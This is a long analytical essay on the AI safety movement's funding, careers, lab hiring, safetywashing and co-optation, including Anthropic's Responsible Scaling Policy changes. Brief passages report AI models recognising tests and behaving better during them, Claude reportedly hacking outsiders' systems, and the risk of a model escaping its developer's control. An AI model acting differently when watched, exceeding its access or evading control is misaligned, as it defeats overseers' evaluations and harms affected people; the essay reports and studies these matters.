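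A second source is Anthropic itself. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company proposed putting 5% of its shares, worth about $56 billion at the offering price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic gave helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts as its main example of how to use the money, and ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not yet decided who would receive grants or how it would govern the fund.

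Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees are the third source. The company matches their gifts of shares with nonvoting stock. Its job advertisements have offered a one-to-one match on up to a quarter of an employee's equity grant, and the earliest employees had more generous terms. Most of this money isn't available yet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) says employees and other insiders who aren't founders could at first sell no more than 10% of the shares the group had agreed to hold. MarketWatch lists further releases between December 15 and February 2 and a much larger one after Anthropic publishes its annual results. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

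The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a separate fortune, owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Its stake was worth roughly $220 billion when investors valued the company at $850 billion. By mid-2026, it had announced only about $130 million in grants. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its "AI resilience" program, which covers model safety along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

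Grantmakers could not spend sums like these quickly. Coefficient gave about $1 billion to all causes in 2025, and at that rate it would need more than a century to give away the founders' pledge alone. Hazell estimates that between 30 and 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

### Which promises are binding

The founders' pledge isn't legally enforceable, so a founder who kept everything would face embarrassment but no lawsuit. Company founders often give less than people expect. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe."

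The Public Benefit Fund needed stockholder approval when Anthropic announced it. That is probably a small obstacle, because a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The board decides on the extra 2% steps. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic generally has the power to elect most of the directors, so in principle the founders do not control that decision.

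The fund's legal form matters more than the vote. Anthropic chose a wholly owned limited liability company instead of a charity, which it says will let it combine different kinds of giving. American private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year and can't return them to the donor. The company's legal form alone imposes neither rule. Anthropic could bind itself with further rules, but until it publishes them, it still controls the shares it promised.

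Some of the employees' money is more secure. Many give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that pays out grants on the donor's suggestion. Donors can't take shares back once they are in the account, though no law sets a deadline for passing them on. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic showed prospective investors a large non-cash expense related to its charitable giving. This is better evidence than a pledge, since a company can't record an expense just because someone hopes to give. The lock-up is also a contract, but it only prevents sales and doesn't require anyone to give.

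Charity law requires the OpenAI Foundation to use its assets for its charitable purposes, and state attorneys general can enforce this. But those purposes are broad enough that it could legally spend nearly everything on medical research.

The main danger for AI safety groups is hiring as if the promised money had arrived. In 2022 some people quit their jobs because they expected grants from FTX's charitable fund. Anthropic has a real business, so its shares are very unlikely to become worthless in a week. But a group that doubles its staff because it expects gifts in spring 2027 is relying on the share price holding up, donors wanting to fund its work, and a few dozen grantmakers moving quickly enough.

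### Do donors buy silence?

Critics fear that organizations funded by Anthropic wealth will stop criticizing Anthropic. This could happen without anyone threatening them. Employees who believe in their company's approach would naturally give more to groups that test its models or improve its alignment methods than to groups that want it to shut down. After some years, the groups seeking a shutdown would be struggling while the others had large staffs, even if every donor had acted sincerely. Drug companies' payments for doctors' education raise the same concern, even when the drugs are good and the lecturers are honest.

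Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has made the most direct allegation. He says that groups privately backed the MisAnthropic Statement, a public statement against Anthropic, but did not sign it because they feared losing funding. He has not named the groups, and there is no public evidence that a donor withdrew money from a signatory or threatened to.

To show that a group stayed silent because of its funding, a critic would need evidence that it wanted to speak, that it stayed quiet, and that a donor was the reason. Hendrycks's account covers all three, but only as a report of private conversations. It may be accurate, but a group that disliked the statement's wording, or didn't want to lose its contacts at Anthropic, might also have found it easier to blame its funders than to tell Hendrycks that it disagreed. Donors would have no reason to retaliate against a group that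 censored itself, so the lack of documented retaliation doesn't show that funding had no effect.

Moskovitz and Tuna have answered part of the concern. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that they had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. But the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic prospers, and a donor who wants to save lives may care about that as much as a greedy donor would care about personal profit.

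Tallinn's giving is better evidence for the defense. He led Anthropic's first funding round, yet his stated priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI development, off-switches and liability laws, which could all cost Anthropic money. An investor in a lab can evidently fund work against its commercial interest. We can't predict what several thousand employees will do from one unusual investor, but some may dislike their employer's policies enough to fund its critics.

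Anthropic's gift to Public First is more ambiguous. The group supports safeguards that would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. But Anthropic, in explaining the donation, also called for tighter controls on chip exports and for action against "distillation," or training a model on a rival's outputs. Those policies may be wise, but they would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competition. A campaign group that takes a company's money should expect people to ask whether the money shaped its agenda.

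There is a conflict of interest, but nobody has shown that it has changed what a particular organization said. Researchers could look for better evidence by surveying grantees anonymously, or by comparing the signatories of critical statements with groups that hold similar views but depend more on Anthropic wealth. They could also check over several years whether organizations that call for binding limits on the labs grow more slowly than those whose work feeds into voluntary commitments. Slower growth would not be conclusive, because groups that call for binding limits might be less effective or less popular with all donors. It would be much stronger evidence if donors with Anthropic shares were clearly less likely to fund these groups than donors without them.

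### Would more funders help?

One proposal is to split up the largest grantmakers, or to use the new money to build rivals to them. If Coefficient Giving had been two equal and independent funders in 2025, the effective number of funders would have been about 3.6 instead of 1.8. But if both halves spent Moskovitz and Tuna's money, the split would do little to reduce the risk, because the couple's bankruptcy or change of mind would affect both.

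Having more funders who judge projects independently would still help good projects get funded. If each funder has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, half of the good projects would go unfunded with one funder, but only one in eight with three. More funders also make bad projects harder to stop. If each has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent funders will fund it. This problem, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, is a serious objection to adding funders in AI safety, where a careless project could publish a dangerous technique or discredit the movement with a government.

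The two calculations favor a small number of large funders who share information, since they can warn one another about harmful projects and still disagree about promising ones. But the warnings could turn into a blacklist. If five funders rely on the same advisers and all drop a group together, that group is no better off than it would be with one funder.

New grantmakers would also have to find staff. Hiring from Coefficient and Longview would weaken those organizations for a time and bring in the same opinions. Hiring from outside the movement, for example from the many aid workers who lost their jobs when the United States cut foreign aid, would bring in fresh views but lead to more early mistakes. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in July 2026 that he saw a great deal of room for other organizations and did not expect his own to be overwhelmingly dominant.

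Grantees that evaluate the labs can refuse payment from them, as METR does for its evaluations. Any group can publish a list of its large donors and say which of them own shares in AI companies. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, but it lets readers judge the work with the conflict in mind.

An endowment would protect a critic better than any of these measures. Once the donor has given the money, they can't punish the recipient by cutting its funding, and an organization that invests the gift outside the AI industry doesn't have to worry about Anthropic's share price. A group that spends $10 million a year would need an endowment of about $200 million if it drew 5% annually, which is nearly six times what SFF gave to all its grantees in 2025. The founders of Anthropic could afford dozens of such gifts and could give some to organizations that want to stop them.

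## Professional careers and the pull of industry jobs

AI safety organizations depend on donors, but they also need researchers, and the frontier labs can outbid almost any other employer for them. The movement could therefore keep all its donors and still weaken if enough of its experienced people took jobs at the companies they worry about. Sociologists have studied paid activism since the 1970s, but mostly in movements whose opponents were not trying to hire their members.

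### Paid staff and written rules

Professionalization is the shift from volunteers and amateurs to paid staff with careers to protect. Formalization is the adoption of written rules, fixed procedures and defined offices. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A neighborhood association can have bylaws and elected officers but no employees, and three salaried friends can run a research nonprofit without any written procedures. Kleidman (1994), in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, adds that a movement's paid staff need not have the credentials expected of professionals elsewhere.

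In 1988 the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg published the best-known study of what these changes do to a movement. She used records and interviews with activists to trace the histories of 13 American organizations that supported legal abortion, six national and seven state or local. *Soc 924*, a university reading list on movement organizations, summarizes one of her findings as that entrepreneurs start groups and professionals stabilize them. Formal structure helped groups survive quiet years because paid staff kept raising money after volunteers lost interest. Paid staff also favored lobbying and other conventional tactics over disruptive ones. Coalitions among formalized groups lasted longer, partly because their staff had time to attend meetings.

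The abortion rights group NARAL is a good example of this pattern. The Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade* gave the movement most of what it wanted, which made supporters harder to mobilize. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* describes how becoming more professional and formal helped NARAL survive, lobby and bring lawsuits. Meanwhile, local volunteers protected clinics and escorted patients, work that lobbyists in Washington could hardly have done.

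*Organizational Dominance and its Consequences in the Online Abortion Rights and Antiabortion Movements* (2012) associates professionalization with survival but also with less innovation in tactics and strategy. Less innovation would be a bigger problem for AI safety than for most movements, because the technology it worries about changes every few months.

Paid staff may not even help an organization survive. Kim (2012), in *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009*, reviews earlier research and finds mixed results. Studies of poor people's organizations and of women's and racial-ethnic organizations found no significant relationship between having paid staff and closing. Among small local peace groups, those with a moderate level of professional staffing were more likely to close than those run entirely by volunteers. A group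 with a payroll but no secure income may be more fragile than one with no staff to pay. Many AI safety nonprofits have a few employees and depend on one large funder, so they look more like those peace groups than like NARAL.

Paid staff don't necessarily drive volunteers away, and the familiar story of managers pushing out citizens is at least exaggerated. Kleidman compared three American peace campaigns: one for neutrality in the 1930s, one begun in 1957 against atomic testing, and the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. In each, professionals discouraged some kinds of volunteering, replaced others and made others easier, for example by training people. Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner found in *Replacing members with managers* that groups with staff but no members have not grown as a share of American advocacy groups since the 1960s.

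### Michels's iron law

The idea that organizations grow cautious as they age draws on an argument Robert Michels set out in 1911. He had belonged to Germany's Social Democratic Party, and he wanted to know why a few leaders ran a party that preached equality. He argued that thousands of members can't manage a party's daily business, so they delegate it. The delegates then learn things that ordinary members don't know, and they control the party's newspapers and money. Most members are content to let them carry on. Michels called this the "iron law of oligarchy."

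The evidence supports a tendency toward oligarchy, but there are exceptions. Kleidman cites a 1956 study by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman of a printers' union in which two parties regularly competed for office and members stayed involved. Craig Jenkins found a case in which paid leaders were more radical than the volunteer members. McAdam, McCarthy and Zald, in *Social Movements*, credit Zald and Ash's 1966 article with undermining the belief that oligarchy was inevitable.

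Only the part of Michels's argument about careers applies to most AI safety organizations, because they never had a voting membership and so have no internal democracy to lose. Michels expected officials to protect their organization because their livelihoods depended on it. AI safety researchers can also protect their livelihoods by getting a job at a lab. The director of a struggling nonprofit may therefore be careful not to offend Anthropic, a possible future employer, even if a public fight would help the nonprofit.

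### From a fellowship to a job

Most newcomers to technical safety research try to enter through a fellowship. Many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a lower rate than Ivy League universities, yet several admit fewer people than they have room for. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to finish research fellowships in 2026, and several hundred more probably graduate each year from the 15 to 20 policy fellowships.

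MATS, a prestigious program that pairs trainees with established researchers, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded organizations in the field. A tally covering several other programs also found a share of around 80% working on AI safety, but its data were weaker, and the share is probably lower for short or remote programs.

If 80% of 2,000 graduates found safety jobs, the field would have to hire 1,600 people in a year, more than the roughly 1,100 jobs in the September 2025 count. That count was probably too low, and some people are counted as graduates more than once because they complete two or three fellowships. Even so, many of the 2026 graduates will probably not find a job in AI safety soon.

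Employers meanwhile complain that they can't find people. They lack experienced researchers who can supervise others, so they select newcomers who need little supervision. Research managers are especially scarce, as are senior operations staff, who have to understand the field and know how to run an organization. When a lab hires someone like this from a nonprofit, the nonprofit loses that person's work and the ability to train the next few recruits.

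The 80% figure counts alumni who joined labs together with those who joined nonprofits, universities or governments, so it doesn't show how many went to labs.

### What the labs pay

The difference in pay begins with trainees. MATS, a nonprofit, paid $12,000 for a ten-week program in the summer of 2025, or $1,200 a week. Anthropic's fellowship for safety researchers paid $2,100 a week that year and offered $3,850 a week to fellows starting in 2026, about three times the MATS rate in 2025.

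The pay gap can be wider for staff. In 2025 Anthropic advertised jobs in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, at $315,000 to $560,000 a year, not counting shares. Britain's AI Security Institute, which competes for many of the same people, was advertising technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000.

A lab's shares may matter more than its salaries. Anthropic's valuation nearly tripled in the nine months between February 2026 and its stock market debut that November, so $200,000 of shares would have grown to about $580,000, ignoring dilution. Nonprofits can't offer comparable gains. They can raise salaries, but a donor who funds ten researchers at lab pay could have funded twenty or thirty at the old nonprofit rates.

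### A model of the independent workforce

A simple calculation shows how much the rate of leaving matters. Suppose that E people start independent safety research each year, meaning research outside the labs, and that a fraction r of all independent researchers leave it each year. The number of researchers, N, stops changing when as many people leave as arrive:

rN = E, so N = E / r

If 100 people enter a field each year and 15% of those in it leave, its size settles at 100/0.15, or about 667 people. If the rate of leaving rises to 30%, the field shrinks to 567 people after one year and 497 after two, and eventually settles at about 333. Half of the eventual loss happens in the first two years.

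Recruiting 200 people a year instead of 100 would bring the total back to 667, but the workforce would be less experienced. If a fraction r leaves each year, the share of researchers with at least five years' experience is (1 − r)⁵, which is 44% when r is 15% and 17% when r is 30%. The original workforce would contain about 296 of these researchers, and the one with higher turnover only 112. A boom in fellowships can therefore hide a loss of senior researchers, and the shortage of supervisors is consistent with such a loss.

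The model assumes everyone is equally likely to leave, but labs probably compete hardest for proven researchers, which would make the loss of experience worse. It also leaves out two things that would offset some of the losses. The prospect of a well-paid lab job may draw people into safety research who would otherwise never have tried it, and some lab employees return to independent work. The rates of entering and leaving are unknown, but they could be estimated if a few large employers and fellowship programs published where their people go each year.

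### What a lab job changes

Lab employees may think better of the labs than others in the movement do because people who consider the labs reckless don't apply. A survey comparing opinions inside and outside Anthropic would find a difference even if nobody had changed their mind there.

Joe Carlsmith formed and published his views about the danger of AI long before he worked for Anthropic. At Open Philanthropy, which he joined full-time in 2019, he wrote long reports on AI systems that might seek power or deceive their makers. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained that he was moving to the company to help design the character of its AI model, Claude.

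A job can still change what people believe. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith wrote that he would try to keep his finances secure enough that he could leave the company or see its shares lose value, but he recognized "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives." A reader asked why he was taking shares at all, since someone who judges Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune for concluding that further training or release would be unsafe. The objection is fair and needn't imply that he is dishonest, since accountants follow a similar rule when they audit a company.

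People who work at AI labs face social as well as financial pressure. Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in 2026, found the social pressure harder to notice. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he writes that shared biases become hard to recognize among intelligent, well-meaning colleagues, and admits that he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. However, Evan Hubinger and two other Anthropic safety researchers publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning while still employed there, so people paid by a lab don't always agree with their employer. Better evidence would come from asking people the same questions before they join a lab and two years later, and comparing their answers with those of people who turned down an offer.

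Lab employment could also redirect research without changing anyone's beliefs, which some members of the movement call "prosaic capture." As AI products become more powerful, labs need more people to make them behave well. Safety researchers have good reasons to take up this work, because it is difficult, interesting and increasingly important. Fewer people then work on older, more speculative questions, such as whether a powerful system that accepts correction is the right goal, and attention to those questions could fall just as the answers become urgent.

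Lab researchers reasonably reply that current systems increasingly resemble the ones the movement feared, and that it would be odd to study imaginary systems when real ones are available. This argument is weaker if some dangers will appear only in more capable models. Nobody knows whether that is so, and it would be reckless for every researcher to rely on the same assumption. Funders could pay for a minority of projects that no product team would choose.

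Independent researchers face a version of this problem too. Many rely on AI agents made by the same few companies. Work that the agents do badly will seem slow and expensive, and researchers may gradually stop doing it without deciding that it matters less.

### When capability counts as safety

Safetywashing means presenting ordinary product or capability work as progress on safety. In 2024 Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested how easily this could happen. They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of ability in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. They combined each model's scores into one capability score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the single scale along which the models differ most. They then calculated how closely the models' rankings on various safety tests followed their capability rankings.

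Scores on several safety tests closely tracked how capable the models were. The correlation was around 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and about the same for ETHICS, a test of moral judgment. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models by capability and by safety score gave the same order. Other tests showed a different pattern. On MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful conduct in text-based games, the correlation was about −0.5, so the more capable models tended to do worse.

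A lab can therefore improve its results on some safety tests just by building a more capable model. Truthfulness still matters even if scores on tests of it rise with capability, and a test with a low correlation to capability isn't necessarily useful. The companies with the most capable models may also have spent the most on safety training, which would produce a correlation without any safetywashing. But if a problem shrinks whenever models improve, safety researchers add little by working on it, and a company shouldn't count the improvement as a sacrifice for safety.

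Later research gives other reasons to distrust the scores. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only 16% of the papers introducing them used statistical methods to compare results. That same year, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than it otherwise would. Neither study recalculated the 2024 correlations for newer models, so the exact figures may be out of date.

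### Access that an employer can withdraw

The best argument for working at a lab is that the dangerous systems are there. Lab employees can study models before release, examine how they work inside and run training experiments that few nonprofits could afford. They can also object to decisions while they can still be changed. Defenders of lab work add that other companies would benefit if the cautious people withdrew, and that a lab can develop cheap safety measures for its competitors to copy.

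Outsiders rarely learn whether such objections succeed, because a company has little reason to announce that it nearly released something dangerous. Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic has done more good than harm, but credits it with bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Outside critics who write papers usually get smaller changes from a company.

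OpenAI's record shows how insecure this influence can be. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. Within a year both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

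OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. This is weaker evidence of a retreat from safety, because the team had only six or seven people, who moved to other jobs in the company, and much of its work was explaining OpenAI's mission to employees and the public. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist.

A company can defend such changes by arguing that safety staff have more influence when they work alongside the people building products, which may be true for everyday risks. But a separate team has a leader who can demand the computing power it was promised and resign publicly if it doesn't arrive, while researchers spread across product teams report to managers who have launch dates to meet.

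When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, the safety movement lost less than the company did. Leike took a similar job at Anthropic within weeks, and others continued safety research elsewhere. They did lose much of their influence over OpenAI.

### Leaving and speaking out

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organization can either leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Complaints carry more weight when the person making them could credibly leave. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and then few are left to complain. Loyalty delays their departure, which helps the organization if they use the time to argue but lets it decay if they keep quiet.

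Hirschman also described how an organization could make dissent harmless without silencing it. Officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War became known as doubters, and their colleagues let them object but discounted the objections as predictable. The officials stayed partly because they believed they could do more good inside. A lab could likewise consult its safety researchers before every release but never let them stop one.

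Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers and later led a team that built internal research tools. He left in part because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence, and he published his letter about three months later, on November 26, 2026. He had mostly been helping to make Anthropic's models more capable, so the company didn't lose a safety researcher when he left.

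His central argument is that employees who think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to accept safety compromises that keep it ahead. They also have a reason to think badly of the competitors, because the more decent OpenAI seems, the harder it is to defend racing against it. People who have built their identity around doing good would find it especially painful to conclude that their work was harmful.

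He thinks the same attitude makes Anthropic less persuasive to other companies. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes him as writing that once a lab has alienated those it wants to influence, "it is difficult to lead them by example." He also called his earlier opinion of Sam Altman "far too cynical."

The letter is more credible because Zarkesh is generous to Anthropic and applies his criticism to himself too. But it is one person's account, and he already had doubts when he left. He then spent three months having hundreds of conversations with journalists, people in AI safety and employees of other labs. Leaving Anthropic removed one source of pressure, but these people have biases too, and he may have absorbed some of them in the way he thinks he absorbed Anthropic's.

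Leaving an AI company can be expensive. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its departure agreements to take back shares that former employees had already earned if they criticized the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them. Even without such terms, an employee who resigns normally loses any shares that haven't yet vested.

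Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic. They may stay because they are satisfied, because their objections work, or because they can't afford to go. These explanations should be easier to tell apart in spring 2027, when many employees will be able to sell most of their shares for the first time. If safety researchers stay once they are rich enough to leave, money probably wasn't what kept them. If many of them move to independent organizations, they could become the experienced supervisors those organizations have been unable to find.

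## Absorption by companies and governments

Sociologists usually call absorption without a real concession "co-optation". But in the study that made the term famous, the institution made major concessions to the people it took in.

### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. Local farm leaders and their allies in Congress were powerful and might have opposed the agency. It avoided a fight by handing much of its farm program to the state agricultural colleges, which worked closely with the Farm Bureau, an organization that mostly represented better-off farmers.

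The sociologist Philip Selznick told this story in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organization's leadership or policymaking to avert threats to its stability or existence. Co-optation protected the TVA, but the farm program did little for tenants and poor farmers. The agency sided with the colleges against other New Deal agencies that were trying to help them. It also backed away from a plan to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public hands.

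Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, in which an organization that needs legitimacy can put outsiders on committees and share the appearance of authority with them, from informal co-optation, in which it has to share actual power with people who can seriously harm it, usually without announcing it. He worried mainly about the effect on the institution doing the absorbing. In a talk fifty years later, reprinted as *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (2015), he still warned that co-optation could compromise too many of an organization's positive goals. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), puts more weight on political conflict and "ruthless domination," so the agency may have relied less on quiet bargaining than Selznick's term suggests.

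Safety researchers inside a lab could in principle change it as much as farm interests changed the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), but those who depend on the lab for their salary, shares and computing power have much less to bargain with. The Farm Bureau had its own members and allies in Congress, and would have kept them if the TVA had broken off relations. On Selznick's account, a lab will give such researchers real power only if someone outside can pressure it on their behalf.

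### How courts absorbed community mediation

*A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) describes how absorption can happen in stages. Its case is community mediation, an American movement of the late 1970s in which trained volunteers helped neighbors settle disputes without going to court. The movement's advocates found the justice system expensive, slow and unresponsive, and also cared about social justice, volunteering and local control. Over the next quarter century, the courts absorbed much of what they had built.

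First, a movement challenges an institution, and the institution finds some reason to deal with it. Courts, for example, had crowded calendars that mediation could help clear. The institution then appropriates the movement's language and techniques, as when a court offers its own "mediation". Next, it assimilates the movement's people and programs. A mediation center that gets its cases and money from a court starts to judge its success by how many cases it settles, and its goals change accordingly. Finally, the institution regulates the practice, for example by deciding who is qualified to mediate, and the remaining activists have to decide whether to accept this, resist it or start again elsewhere.

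The courts' absorption of the mediation movement didn't require anyone to act in bad faith. Courts got shorter calendars and many people got cheaper, faster settlements, which the movement had wanted. But the movement lost much of the local control that had made mediation an alternative to the courts.

Some of the AI safety movement's language has already been appropriated. For years, the movement used "superintelligence" for what it feared. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, as a term of national pride.

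The model is less helpful for telling co-optation from success, because an institution that sincerely adopted a movement's whole program would also borrow its language, hire its people and write rules for its practices. Distinguishing the two requires looking at what the institution gave up.

### A test for co-optation

An institution has made a real concession if it gave something up to do what the movement wanted and would not have done so otherwise. What it gave up is fairly easy to estimate, but it is much harder to know what it would have done without the movement, especially when a safety measure also protects a company from lawsuits or theft. Useful evidence includes the timing of the decision and whether similar companies under less pressure did the same.

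A concession is also worth little if the institution can quietly withdraw it, so outsiders must still be able to check what the institution does and object. To do this, they need information the institution doesn't fully control and enough independence to use it.

The movement has won a real gain when an institution deals with its representatives and makes a concession that outsiders can check. A concession made without such dealings is preemption, in Gamson's sense. If the movement supplies people, language or goodwill and the institution gives up nothing significant in return, that is co-optation. When outsiders can't tell whether a concession is real, the case remains undecided. In American law, "preemption" also means a federal law overriding state laws, referred to below as "overriding."

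### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic made one of the AI safety movement's central demands company policy, at least on paper, by publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP's if-then commitments required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to the first version, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety work.

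Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy led the company to activate its third safety level in May 2025, including software that screens prompts and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. California, New York and the European Union later began to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

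Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise to pause. It lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the more demanding measures are in the second list. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but the goals are not "hard commitments." It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. Its models at the time did not yet require that review, though the company said it was running pilots.

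Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so Anthropic could not use them to make a strong case that others should act. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. As an example, Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible." Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it said this would have betrayed the policy's purpose.

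The person who led the rewriting defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The policy had always allowed revisions, and it had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if competitors made no similar ones. But the post admits that readers could easily think Anthropic had committed itself irrevocably, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post replied that Anthropic employees had never described the promise as depending on other companies, and called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the promise was a mistake, but wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later."

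The screening software and the copied frameworks are real gains, and the laws are even better because a company can't repeal them when they become inconvenient. The promise to pause looks more like co-optation. Anthropic says it met the third safety level "at reasonable costs," and it dropped the promise before reaching the levels that might have forced it to stop. The promise had already helped its reputation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and the RSP was its best-known one. This doesn't show that anyone intended to deceive them. A company that stopped alone might have handed the lead to a less careful rival, as many people in the movement also believe.

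### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, published nine complaints about Anthropic's actions over the past year. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list. Four of the complaints are about speed: Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, agreed to $500 billion in computing deals, spent heavily on using AI to accelerate its research, and reported that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Two are about its rules. One of these concerns the new Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the other a separate compliance framework that has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

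The other three are about Anthropic's conduct in Washington. After incidents in which Claude hacked into outsiders' systems, the company wrote to Congress blaming a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. After signing an accord at the White House, it said that "you can't do safety from second place". It had also given lawmakers a draft bill that many safety advocates thought weaker than the one already before Congress.

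Amodei replied that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't get harsh criticism basically every day, and that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. He attributed the chips, the computing deals and the research spending to ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and he defended the changes to the RSP as necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the draft bill better.

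He then gave his own list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or favor. The company had supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when regulation was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had put aggressive biological safeguards on its models, delayed the release of its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China and fought with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic lost a lot by these decisions, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

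Amodei's general defense is what he calls the race to the top, in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure makes others copy it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this works in hiring. When a candidate joins because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 fits his account.

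SB 53 is the best item on Calvin's list. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it binds companies that would have preferred no law. Encode, Calvin's organization, was one of its sponsors. So the movement's representatives helped shape the law and won a concession that outsiders can check, which is a real gain. The biological safeguards are harder to judge because companies have their own reasons not to help terrorists, but competitors with weaker filters faced the same risk and chose differently.

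The two lists measure different things, so adding them up can't settle the argument. Amodei counts sacrifices, while Calvin's complaint is largely about the direction in which a company pushes AI development. A company can give up a great deal of revenue and still speed that development up. To a campaigner who wants it to go slower, "ordinary business" is the problem. Amodei admits the tension, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company but that "being ahead also accelerates the field." His theory can justify almost any sacrifice except the loss of Anthropic's place near the front, which a real slowdown might require.

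### The leaked draft bill

*Politico* published the draft bill on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the labs and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

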